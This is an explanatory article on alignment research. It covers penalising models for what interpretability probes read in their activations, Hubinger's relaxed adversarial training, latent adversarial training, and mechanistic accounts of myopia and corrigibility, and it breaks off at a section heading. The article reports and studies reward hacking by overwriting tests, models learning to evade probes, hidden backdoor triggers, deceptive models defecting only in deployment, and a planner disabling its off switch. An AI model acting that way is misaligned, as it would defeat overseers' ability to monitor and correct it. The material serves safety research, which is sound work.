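# Training AI models to be myopic or corrigible by penalising what transparency tools find inside them

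## How a reading of a model's internals can enter its training

Transparency tools, also called interpretability tools, are methods for reading what an AI model computes internally. Since 2019, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have proposed using these tools during training. An overseer (a human, a model, or both together) would inspect the model's internal computation and penalise the model for how it thinks as well as for what it does. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026. Researchers disagree about whether such training removes unsafe thinking or only teaches the model to hide it. The answer depends largely on how the training uses the tools' readings.

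### Loss, reward and gradient descent

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these through training instead of designing the model's computation themselves. In initial training, they feed the model text and compute a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Gradient descent then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the loss, and moves the parameter slightly that way, lowering the loss in small steps.

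The next stage is post-training, to which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-reward responses more probable. Several of the experiments on internal readings use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response gets an "advantage", A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

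In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained models on coding problems with a reward of 0.5 for a program that compiles and 3 more for passing all the tests. Suppose four programs compile and two of them pass, one by solving the problem and the other by overwriting the tests so that anything would pass. The rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the mean of 2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 1.5 gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Both passing programs have an advantage of +1, so the update makes both more likely. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as the second program does, is known as reward hacking.

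The developers wanted correct programs but rewarded passed tests. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) formalises the general situation, in which developers cannot compute the true reward they want to maximise, so they train on a proxy. A common precaution is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit the proxy, though some recent training runs leave it out.

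### Activations and probes

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations vary with the input and carry whatever the model has computed about the text so far, whereas the parameters change only when training updates them.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one thing. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To fit one, Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a model respond to toxic comments, averaged its activations over the tokens of each response, and used a separate text classifier to label each response toxic or not. With 500 such examples they fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the label from the activations.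 They repeated this for every layer and kept the layer where the probe did best. Wu and Tang built a similar tool in fewer steps. They wrote pairs of sentences differing in a single concept, such as taking an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the differences between the paired activations. This average is a direction in activation space, and a response scores high if its activations point that way.

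To turn a probe's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold above which responses are flagged. Suppose a model writes 10,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. At the chosen threshold, the probe flags 95 of the deceptive responses and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so its true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 1%. About half of the 194 flags are wrong, because honest responses are so much more common. With a lower threshold, the probe would flag more deceptive responses but also more honest ones. In Cundy and Gleave (2025), *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, the true positive rate of one detector rose from 35% to 99.8% as the permitted false positive rate went from 0 to 25%. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a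 randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

The 95% in the example is plausible. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%, although they measured false positives on ordinary chat unrelated to deception. Such figures may not hold for other material, because a detector's accuracy depends on the setting and the type of lie, as Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDecept*. They looked for misleading reports by AI agents on long tasks with email, shopping and payment applications, and trained separate linear probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording.

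### Why good behaviour in training is not enough

A reward acts on a model only through what the model does in training. If two internal procedures give the same responses to the training prompts, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either one. A coding model that always writes correct programs may be aiming to write correct programs, or it may be aiming to pass tests and never have come across one it could cheat. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model whose actual goal matches the one its developers meant the reward to teach.

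People worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal other than the intended one, understands that it is in training, and behaves well to keep that goal and pursue it later. More reward for good behaviour does not help, since the model is already earning it. One ingredient already exists, since some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently in each, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AAP press release on the international safety report. That ability alone does not show that any of them has a hidden goal.

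*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a model's output may reveal. The researchers asked two "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have some property, about the same hidden goal. Both denied having it, but only one was telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told which denial was the lie. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. The researchers had planted the goals themselves, and a goal that arose unplanned might leave a fainter trace. Still, the activations contained information that the text lacked, which is the main reason for wanting to use internal readings in training.

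The early proposals named two properties for an overseer to look for. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed immediate standard, not by the output's later consequences. A corrigible model accepts, or helps with, correction and shutdown by the people in charge. Neither should have a reason to deceive its trainers, because a myopic model has no later plan to protect and a corrigible model does not resist having its goals changed.

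The general reason for doubt is Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The specific fear is obfuscation, in which the model's internals or reasoning change so that a check no longer detects the behaviour it is meant to catch, even though the behaviour continues.

### Four routes from the reading to the model

The most indirect route is through the labels on the training data. Cundy and Gleave fitted a lie detector on the 5% of their examples for which they assumed reliable labels, then ran it over the rest. Their simulated labellers tended to prefer a deceptive answer unless the detector flagged it, in which case a more careful and more expensive labeller took over. They trained the model on the resulting preferences, using GRPO in some runs and direct preference optimization (DPO) in others. DPO takes pairs of responses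 and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz used a probe's toxicity scores to build such pairs directly. The original model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answer with the lowest score became the preferred one and the answer with the highest the rejected one. In both experiments, the scoring was complete before the model began to learn from the labels. Scoring mistakes could still do harm because, for example, a lie that the detector missed went into the data as a good answer.

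A reading can also serve as the reward itself, with the detector attached to a frozen copy of the model. In *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to retract or correct its own false claims. Whenever the model wrote a correction, a frozen copy of the original model processed the same text, and a probe on the copy's activations estimated the probability that the correction had fixed the error. That estimate went into the reward. The model in training could therefore raise its score only by writing different text. This is close to standard practice, since an ordinary reward model is often a language model with a linear readout on its last layer.

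Reading the live model instead of a frozen copy changes what the training can exploit. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) attached their probe to the model they were training, set the threshold at a 5% false positive rate, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe fired. In the coding example above, a penalty of 3 on the program that overwrote the tests would cut its reward from 3.5 to 0.5. Its advantage would fall from +1 to about −0.6, and the honest solution's would rise to about +1.7. Wu and Tang also read the live model, but they used no threshold. A response lost more reward the further it scored above its group's average on the shortcut direction.

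A model trained against a live reading can escape the penalty in two ways. It can write responses that the probe misjudges, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion and which is also possible when the probe reads a frozen copy. Or its activations can shift so that the probe no longer fires on the same kind of text, which they call representation evasion. They measure this shift by running the same response through the trained and original models and comparing the probe's scores. Both kinds of evasion appeared in their runs, so a model can learn to shift its activations even when its only feedback is a number at the end of each response.

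The most direct method is to send gradients through the detector. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained a model on toxic comments with the loss L = L_LM + λp, where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, p is the probe's estimate that the activations are toxic, and λ sets how much the probe counts. They held the probe's own weights fixed. Because p is part of the loss, its gradient gives the change to the model's parameters that would lower the probe's score fastest. Reinforcement learning has to discover by trial which responses score well, whereas here each update includes exact information about how to lower the score, whether or not the text improves. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay defending research in this area, describes this as a strong signal about how to break the probe. The essay leaves open how much harder a probe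 is to break without those gradients. One commenter expected reinforcement learning to be worse because they thought the evasion it teaches would carry over to more probes.

### Fixed and retrained detectors

In any method that reads the live model, the probe's weights may be fixed at the start of training or updated as the model changes. For example, a probe might give harmful responses a score of about +2 and harmless ones about −2, with the threshold at 0. If training shifts the activations so that every score drops by 5, harmful responses score about −3 and harmless ones about −7, so the fixed probe flags nothing. An updated probe with its threshold at −5 would separate the two groups as well as before.

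Scores can drift like this even when the model isn't trained against the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used probes only to measure whether a model represented a problem's answer as derivable. In ten runs that collapsed during reinforcement learning, the original probe's average score for underivable problems had moved to the "derivable" side of the cutoff. The derivable problems still scored higher, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99, so the error came mostly from the outdated cutoff. This fits with Wu and Tang's finding that after ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty on the reading, their concept directions were almost identical to those of the original model (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction).

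Researchers disagree about whether to update the probe during training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that a probe refitted every hundred steps or so is more worrying than a fixed one. A model can evade a fixed probe by shifting its activations away from what that probe's particular weights detect, and a new probe fitted afterwards will probably work. To evade a repeatedly refitted probe, the model would need activations that no probe can read, and continual refitting pushes it towards them. The paper acknowledges, however, that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

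*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) tested the point on models that lacked a working mechanism for refusing harmful requests. When the probe was fixed, the models' activations moved across its boundary, but the models still produced mostly harmful text. Refitting the probe during training, or restarting it from scratch at every step, substantially reduced harmful compliance with a modest loss of usefulness. A newly fitted linear probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer, so the models had not become unreadable. This is evidence against the worry, at least for harmful content and with a KL penalty holding the model near its starting point. It does not settle what would happen in a longer run, or with a concept like deception that a model may represent in several ways.

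A probe refitted only after training has ended does not influence the model, so it can serve as a check. Wehner and Fritz refitted probes this way on models they had trained with gradients through a probe. The new probes detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.973, about the same as for a model trained without any probe. However, they ran each condition once, on a small model, and toxicity is easy to see in the text itself.

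## Relaxed adversarial training: the 2019 proposal

The plan to penalise a model for how it thinks grew out of the older problem of how to be sure of a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody can test. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote about this problem in the essay "Worst-case guarantees". A powerful system could do irreversible damage in a single failure, so good average performance would not be enough. Christiano wanted a training method that would rule out one class of failure on every input but tolerate ordinary mistakes. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, formalised the idea and worked out what would have to be true for it to succeed.

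### Acceptable behaviour and inputs nobody can build

Christiano calls the failures to rule out "unacceptable" behaviour. A useful notion of acceptability has to meet two conditions. First, developers can be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour every time must not make a hard task much harder to learn. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. A self-driving car crash is tragic but acceptable, whereas deliberately covering it up is not. Christiano hoped that unacceptable behaviour would stay easy to recognise as models improved. For example, a chess program that murders its opponent has clearly behaved unacceptably, however well it plays. Hubinger's candidates for acceptability included corrigibility, non-deception and myopia.

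Developers could add a term for acceptability to the reward. This would cover the average case on inputs like those in training, but it would not guarantee acceptable behaviour on different inputs, or from a model whose internal goal differs from the reward. Adversarial training adds an adversary that searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and penalises the model on the inputs it finds. If the adversary could find every such input, a model that came through the training would behave acceptably on every input.

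No adversary has come close to that. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) tried to build a very reliable classifier for filtering out text completions in which someone gets injured. They gave people a tool for finding passages that fooled the classifier, then trained the classifier on the passages they found. This training increased the time a person with the tool needed to find a failure from about 13 minutes to 26, but people could still find failures.

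A longer search for inputs that cause bad behaviour would not uncover some failures. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two large primes and was still unfactored as of December 2026. Suppose a model checks every input for the two factors, behaves badly if it finds them, and otherwise behaves well. The check takes one multiplication, but nobody can currently compute the factors. An adversary could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write an input that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone later publishes the factors, the model may well encounter them in deployment.

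The example is contrived, but any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce would work the same way. A model trained on web text might change its behaviour only when it sees text from the year 2030. An adversary could easily type a false date, but would find it much harder to imitate the web of a future year convincingly. Hubinger also considered conditions that might have been impossible to satisfy, such as an input containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019 an adversary could not have shown that such an input existed.

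### Pseudo-inputs and the penalty

Christiano's remedy was to relax the adversary's task, hence the name "relaxed adversarial training". The adversary only has to describe an input, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce one. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, and the model is penalised if it would behave unacceptably in the situation described.

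Christiano wanted the adversary to be able to find pseudo-inputs easily whenever the model has a failure, and he wanted it to be possible for a model to behave acceptably on all of them. The second requirement limits what the adversary may describe. If it could describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", even a very good model would fail on them, so training could never remove the failure.

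In Hubinger's notation, M is the model, x is an input, and α is a pseudo-input, treated as a test that an input either passes or fails. The overseer is Amp(M), an amplified version of the model, which in the simplest case is a human who can consult M while answering questions. Including M in the overseer is meant to keep the overseer more capable than M, because a human with access to M should be able to obtain any information M contains.

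Amp(M) has two jobs. It acts as the adversary, Adv(M), by answering the question of which pseudo-input is most likely to bring out unacceptable behaviour in M. Then it acts as the checker, C, and answers whether M would in fact be unacceptable there. In the first version of the scheme the penalty was simply the checker's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no:

L_M = C(M, Adv(M))

Hubinger replaced the yes or no with a probability, since a failure matters more if it is likely to come up. Writing α for the pseudo-input that the adversary chose, and P_M for the overseer's estimate of a probability, the penalty becomes

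L_M = P_M(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) × P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy)

The penalty multiplies the probability that the described situation arises in deployment by the probability that the model then acts unacceptably. If the overseer puts the chance of meeting the RSA factors at one in a million per input, and the chance that the model then misbehaves at 90%, the penalty is 0.0000009. A situation that arises once in a thousand inputs, and in which the model misbehaves 1% of the time, gives a penalty of 0.00001, about eleven times as much. The formula counts a small lie the same as sabotage if both are unacceptable, though Hubinger notes that an expected cost could replace the probability.

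With this version, developers don't need rules about which descriptions are fair, because a far-fetched one has a first factor close to zero. The adversary also becomes less important. The product is the probability that the described situation arises and the model fails in it, so it can never exceed the model's total probability of failure. It equals the total when the description covers every input on which the model fails. The adversary could therefore offer "an input on which M is unacceptable" and leave the overseer to estimate the total without any help. Hubinger still saw two reasons to keep a real adversary. Developers can restrict its descriptions to a form that is easy to check, and they can train it to find descriptions that make the second factor high.

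One reader of the post raised a difficulty with the first factor. What happens in deployment depends partly on the model that training produces, and penalising a situation changes that model, so the overseer's forecast would affect the outcome it is trying to predict. The overseer could avoid this by estimating what would happen if training stopped now and the current model were deployed.

### How much a clean training record is worth

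If a model's failures are random, a long record of good behaviour already gives some assurance. Let p be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at any one step, the same in training and in deployment, with each step independent of the others. Before training, assume that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n acceptable steps and no failures, the probability density for p is (n+1)pⁿ, which piles up near 1. The chance that the next m steps are all acceptable is pᵐ averaged over that density:

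∫₀¹ (n+1) pⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

After n acceptable training steps, the chance of at least one failure in m deployment steps is m/(n+m+1). After a million acceptable training steps, 10,000 deployment steps carry a risk of about 1%. If deployment is as long as training, the risk is about 50%. A deployment much shorter than training is therefore fairly safe, but Hubinger thought this condition was hard to meet.

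The risk is much lower if developers can recover from isolated failures. If it takes d failures to cause a disaster, a single-failure risk of ε becomes a disaster risk of about εᵈ. With d = 2, the 1% falls to about one in ten thousand. If the two failures must be consecutive, the risk is roughly εᵈ/mᵈ⁻¹, here on the order of one in a hundred million.

This guarantee holds only if p is the same in training and deployment. A deceptive model behaves well whenever it sees signs of training, so its training record is perfect for any n and is no evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Hubinger calls this conditional defection. The model searches for differences between training and deployment, and developers could restore the guarantee only by removing every difference it might detect.

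Even if a deceptive model could not tell training from deployment, it could still defect at random, and its defection might happen to fall in deployment. Suppose it has probability p of not defecting at each step, and gains only if it gets through n training steps without defecting and then defects at least once in m deployment steps. It gains with probability pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), which is highest when pᵐ = n/(n+m). With that value of p, a model that got through training would defect in deployment with probability m/(n+m), almost the same as for an innocent model with random faults. Making training and deployment indistinguishable would therefore bring even a deceptive model back within the original bound.

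### Hard cases beyond the hidden trigger

A model may run a learning or search process, for example by working out a new policy for each task. Hubinger warns that even if the model is acceptable, the results of that process may not be. The model could have the right objective and still produce an unacceptable policy, and a deceptive model could deliberately search for policies that serve its own goals.

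Other models behave well only because of some limitation. A model might not be deceptive now but become so with more time to think, or after learning more about its situation. Hubinger calls this suboptimality alignment. It makes the overseer's job much bigger, because the overseer has to verify what the model would do in every state of knowledge it might later reach. Other AI systems in the environment might also look for ways to make the model misbehave.

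A model might also contain its own copy of the overseer's test. If the model uses this copy to decide how to behave, whether it behaves acceptably depends on how closely the copy matches the original. The model could instead use the copy to predict which defections the overseer would miss. Hubinger suggests showing the overseer the model's training history, so that the overseer can check how the copy arose.

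Another reader objected that the adversary has a harder task than the model, because proposing something is usually harder than checking it. The adversary has to think of a dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise the situation when it comes. This objection is much weaker if the model has already worked out its own trigger, since an adversary with good enough tools could find the trigger inside the model. But if a model would turn deceptive only after learning something new, there may be no trigger to find yet.

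### Recursion and oversight

Hubinger had to divide the problem in two because the overseer is built out of the model. The recursion problem is how to stop Amp(M) from behaving unacceptably when M does. The oversight problem is how an acceptable Amp(M) can make an unacceptable M acceptable.

For the recursion problem, Hubinger relies on human involvement, at least early on, and on the overseer only having to handle models that training could actually reach. An older, trusted version of the model could oversee a newer one, provided the newer one has not had time to learn to deceive it. If that would take at least 1,000 training steps, the old version could run a binary search over the saved copies after 999 steps and find where unacceptable behaviour first appeared in about ten checks. The developers would then go back to just before that point and retrain differently. The search works only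 if the fault persists once it has appeared, and the procedure requires a conservative estimate of how fast a model can learn to deceive its overseer.

The oversight problem comes down to four conditions, where ε is the highest risk the developers will accept:

1. If the overseer estimates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment at less than ε, the true probability is less than ε.
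2. If a model's true probability is greater than ε, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a good model that the overseer is confident is below ε.

Accurate estimates look hard to get because the overseer has to judge situations it can't sample, such as inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger thinks the task may still be manageable. The overseer can ignore any condition that M can't test for, since that condition shouldn't affect what M does. If M can test for a condition, an amplified M should have information about it too.

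Bad models are easier to catch because the overseer does not have to prove that a model is bad. It can start out unsure about every model and stay unsure until it has seen enough of the model's workings to know that it would have noticed a problem. If part of a model is opaque, the adversary can propose any failure that the visible parts don't rule out. A bad model then fails the overseer's check unless it can make the overseer falsely confident in it.

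The same suspicion makes it harder to approve a good model. An overseer that trusted nothing would reject every dangerous model, but also every useful one. The good model has to be acceptable, and the overseer has to be able to confirm this with high certainty, without the model losing much performance. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition.

### Why the scheme rests on transparency

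To satisfy that condition, Amp(M) has to be able to inspect M's internals. Hubinger concludes that the rest of the scheme mostly follows if a good model can be made transparent enough for its overseer to verify it, without performing much worse or becoming much harder to train. If no method can achieve that, the scheme has little chance. The standard is high because Amp(M) must have more information about M than M itself has on the questions that matter for oversight, which mostly concern M's internal structure.

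Hubinger describes three ways to make a model transparent and expects to need some combination of them. In transparency by inspection, the overseer uses tools to study the model after training. Transparency by training rewards the model for being easy to understand, and transparency by architecture gives it a structure that is easier to understand from the start. Together, these methods would have to reveal what the model knows about the world, which factors drive its decisions, and what it would do in situations that nobody can construct. If the model runs a search, they would also have to reveal the search's objective.

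One of Hubinger's two sketches divides a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. Developers would build these divisions into the architecture, inspect the model to confirm that the parts had stayed separate, and reward it during training for keeping them separate. The overseer could then read the objective directly and would only have to check that the other parts favoured no particular values. Some readers doubted that capable models would divide so neatly. In the other sketch, developers train a model that only predicts and has no objective, and a human uses inspection tools to draw on its knowledge when making decisions. One reader objected that accurate prediction may require search. To forecast a company's share price, for example, a model might have to work out whether the company's engineers will solve a technical problem.

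In 2019 no tool could do what either sketch required, and progress was slow. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2023 survey, still listed an empirical test of relaxed adversarial training as future work.

### Latent adversarial training

Researchers built only part of the scheme, and that part came from a different way of relaxing the adversary's task. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Adam Jermyn (2022) proposed having the adversary change the model's activations while the model processes an ordinary input. Jermyn calls the model in training the "Agent" and the adversary the "Surgeon". The Surgeon looks for a change to the activations that makes the Agent do badly, and training then updates the Agent to behave well despite the change.

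The RSA-2048 model must have activations somewhere that represent whether it has seen the factors. The Surgeon gets around the factoring problem by setting those activations as if the model had seen the factors, without needing the factors itself. The bad behaviour will then appear during training, where the penalty can act on it.

An unrestricted Surgeon can always make the model fail. To make a language model write "kill", it can push the last layer's activations towards that word, and the model learns nothing useful from failing this way. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. A commenter pointed out that a size limit might bring back the original difficulty. If the RSA activation has to be very large to trigger the bad behaviour, the Surgeon would have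 to raise it through many small changes in earlier layers, and finding those could be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones, and Jermyn liked the idea.

Jermyn did not expect the method to fix a model that was already robustly deceptive, since such a model might scramble its internal computations too much for the Surgeon to work. Training would have to use the Surgeon from the beginning, while any deception was still a simple switch between good and bad behaviour. A commenter asked whether the method would itself push models towards scrambled internals, and Jermyn agreed that it would to some extent.

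The first large experiments came in 2024. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), Casper and colleagues found that training against changed activations made models more robust to new kinds of attack and to trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. The method needed no examples of the trigger. A model with a trojan is the nearest laboratory equivalent of the RSA-2048 model. The adversary was untargeted, meaning that it looked for any change to the activations that raised the model's loss on examples of good behaviour.

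Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific aim, such as getting the model to comply with a harmful request. They were responding to evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities rather than removing them. Adding this targeted training improved a wide variety of existing safety methods.

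Later work has turned the method into a fairly standard recipe. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which used it as a point of comparison, gives the details. Each training example has a prompt x, a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The model's earlier layers, f, turn the prompt into activations, the adversary adds a perturbation δ, and the later layers, g, turn the result into text. The objective is

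min over θ, max over δ, of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) − ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ < 6

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ is the usual loss for predicting text. The adversary tries to make the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, over 16 rounds of gradient steps. The training then changes the parameters to reverse the effect. The researchers perturbed the model at four depths, from the initial embedding of the text to layer 24, and ran 500 training steps.

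According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a perturbation aimed at one fixed harmful answer tends to produce the same kind of failure repeatedly. Real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, use varied methods such as role-play, computer code and other languages. Chen and colleagues therefore use an adversary with no fixed target. It learns several perturbations at once, injects each at an early layer, and measures the resulting shift in activations at a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts. These shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the adversary maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The norm is large when the shifts are large and point in different directions. For two shifts of length 1, it is about 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right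 angles.

The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all the perturbations, while a penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. On three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues report much better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. Their adversary also produced more varied harmful answers than earlier ones. This variety matters for the original proposal because an adversary that finds only one kind of failure can't show that the model is safe from others.

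*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) replaced examples of harm with 66 statements about personality traits. Earlier latent adversarial training used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 benign ones. The adversary looks for perturbations that would produce answers at odds with the desired traits, and the model learns to keep to those traits. In a follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements. Training on a general trait and hoping that harmlessness follows is closer in spirit to Hubinger's acceptability than training on a list of harms, although the training still measures the trait by the model's answers.

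### The parts nobody has built

In latent adversarial training, a perturbation serves as a pseudo-input, representing a situation that nobody has to construct. The method covers only the second factor in Hubinger's penalty, how the model behaves once the situation has arisen, and doesn't estimate how likely the situation is. The limit on the perturbation's size is a crude substitute for that estimate, because a small perturbation may correspond to no text that anyone could write, and a real input may move the activations further than the limit allows.

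Estimating the probability of rare events is a research problem of its own. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, ordinary sampling would need about a billion runs to see it happen once. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares methods for estimating such probabilities without having to observe the event. Christiano contributed to the work. It uses a deliberately simple case, the probability that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, outputs one particular token. ARC sees the approach as a possible defence against deceptive alignment. Hubinger's overseer would have the much harder task of estimating the probability of a whole class of behaviour over whatever inputs the model encounters in the world.

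The biggest missing part is the overseer. Chen and colleagues' adversary uses activations to choose its perturbations, but the training scores the model only on the text it produces. The probe experiments of 2025 and 2026 judge a model partly by its internals, but they apply the probes to whatever responses the model writes, with no adversary describing situations that might bring out something worse. Nobody appears to have combined such an adversary with judging the model's internals, let alone with an overseer amplified from the model itself. The experiments also generally start from finished models, whereas Jermyn and Hubinger both wanted the checks in place before deception could arise.

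Hubinger later preferred a version without pseudo-inputs, in which the overseer inspects the model directly for a property such as myopia. This removes the need to imagine dangerous situations or estimate their probability, but the scheme depends on finding a property that rules out deception and that transparency tools can verify.

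## Myopia and corrigibility as the properties to check

Hubinger (2019), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, asks which property is easiest to train and verify, such that every model that has it and earns a high average reward is safe. This question concerns how hard it is to produce acceptable models, whereas Christiano's second condition for acceptability concerned how hard it is to choose acceptable actions. Training must be able to find a model with the property, and an amplified overseer must be able to confirm that the model has it, both without too much difficulty.

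### Why the property has to be about mechanism

"Never deceives its overseers" is a claim about what a model does on every possible input, so confirming it from behaviour would require trying every input. More generally, Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has some given behaviour. The theorem does not strictly rule out a check for a network of fixed size reading a text of limited length, because that is a finite object, but the check would have to cover more inputs than anyone could ever run.

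A mechanistic property concerns how the model produces its outputs, and an overseer could in principle confirm it by inspection. For example, someone checking that a pocket calculator never transmits its results could try every sequence of keys next to a radio receiver, or open the case and see that it has no transmitter.

People usually define corrigibility by how a model behaves, but a model that intends to resist correction as soon as it can get away with it will accept every correction until then. Hubinger was therefore dissatisfied with the existing definitions, which gave an overseer nothing definite to look for, and tried to describe what each kind of corrigibility would look like inside a model. Hubinger assumes that a capable model runs its own search, using a world model to predict what would follow from each option and an objective to rank the predictions.

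### Three kinds of corrigibility

A model is instrumentally corrigible if it accepts correction as a means to its goal. Its objective points to something in its world model, roughly "whatever my trainers want", and corrections help it learn what that is. Hjalmar Wijk, commenting on the post, had long preferred this kind of corrigibility, since a model with the right pointer would also try to communicate better and avoid coercing people, without its designers having to build in those behaviours separately. But the pointer has to be almost exactly right. A model that points to "whatever my trainers say they want" has reason to influence what they say, and it would accept corrections only as far as they served that wrong target. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied to Wijk that a model with the right pointer is simply aligned, and that researchers had coined "corrigibility" as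 a contrast to alignment because they did not trust anyone to get the pointer right.

Christiano's proposal, act-based corrigibility, is meant to tolerate some error in the pointer. The model follows people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how the model itself should change. People generally want their systems to be easier to correct, so a model that is roughly corrigible should help people make it more so. Christiano calls this a "broad basin" of corrigibility, because models that start anywhere near corrigibility should move towards it.

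For this to work, the model must be willing to revise its own starting assumptions about what people want. A reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule has no obvious motive to do so, because it applies its prior to the evidence rather than replacing the prior. Hubinger answers that people do it all the time. For example, a new assistant may assume that the director likes short reports, but also believe that the director knows their own preferences better than the assistant does. Because of the second belief, which Hubinger calls a pre-prior, the assistant gives up the first when the two conflict. Hubinger expected pre-priors to be fairly common in trained models, because they help a model correct its own biases. When asked in the comments to define act-based corrigibility, though, Hubinger admitted that there was no satisfactory definition.

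The third kind is indifference, which means the model does not care whether people modify it or shut it down. Hubinger describes the mechanism as a stop gradient in the world model. In software for training networks, a stop gradient makes the optimiser treat a quantity as a constant, even though the optimiser could change it. Similarly, an indifferent model still predicts whether people will shut it down, but treats that prediction as fixed when it plans.

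Suppose a delivery robot expects a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it starts work. If it does its job, it will deliver 100 parcels unless it is switched off, which makes 70 on average. If it first disables the switch, it will lose a little time but deliver 95 for certain, so an ordinary planner disables the switch. A planner with the stop gradient applies the 30% chance to both options. It scores working at 70 and disabling the switch at 66.5, so it goes to work. But the stop gradient also gives the planner no reason to protect the switch. If a slightly faster route would deliver 101 parcels but sever the switch's cable, the planner scores that route at 70.7 and takes it. Hubinger therefore does not claim that indifference alone makes a model acceptable.

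Hubinger argues that agents with such a one-way restriction may be common. Any agent that cares about the real world will change its world model to match the world, but has no interest in changing the world to match the model, although that would close the gap just as well. Its optimisation is therefore already restricted to one direction. Wijk still thought indifference "extremely fragile", and Demski tended to agree, though both hoped that myopia might turn out to be a more natural case of it.

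An indifferent model may also produce a new policy, or build a new system, that lacks the stop gradient. The 2019 scheme has the same problem, since a model's own search may produce something unacceptable. Hubinger suggests that the overseer could also verify that the model prefers every policy it produces to have the same restriction.

Hubinger wanted to use indifference to make models myopic. If the stop gradient surrounds everything except the model's current question, the model considers how best to answer that question and does not optimise anything beyond it.

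### Myopia and the tree of consulting humans

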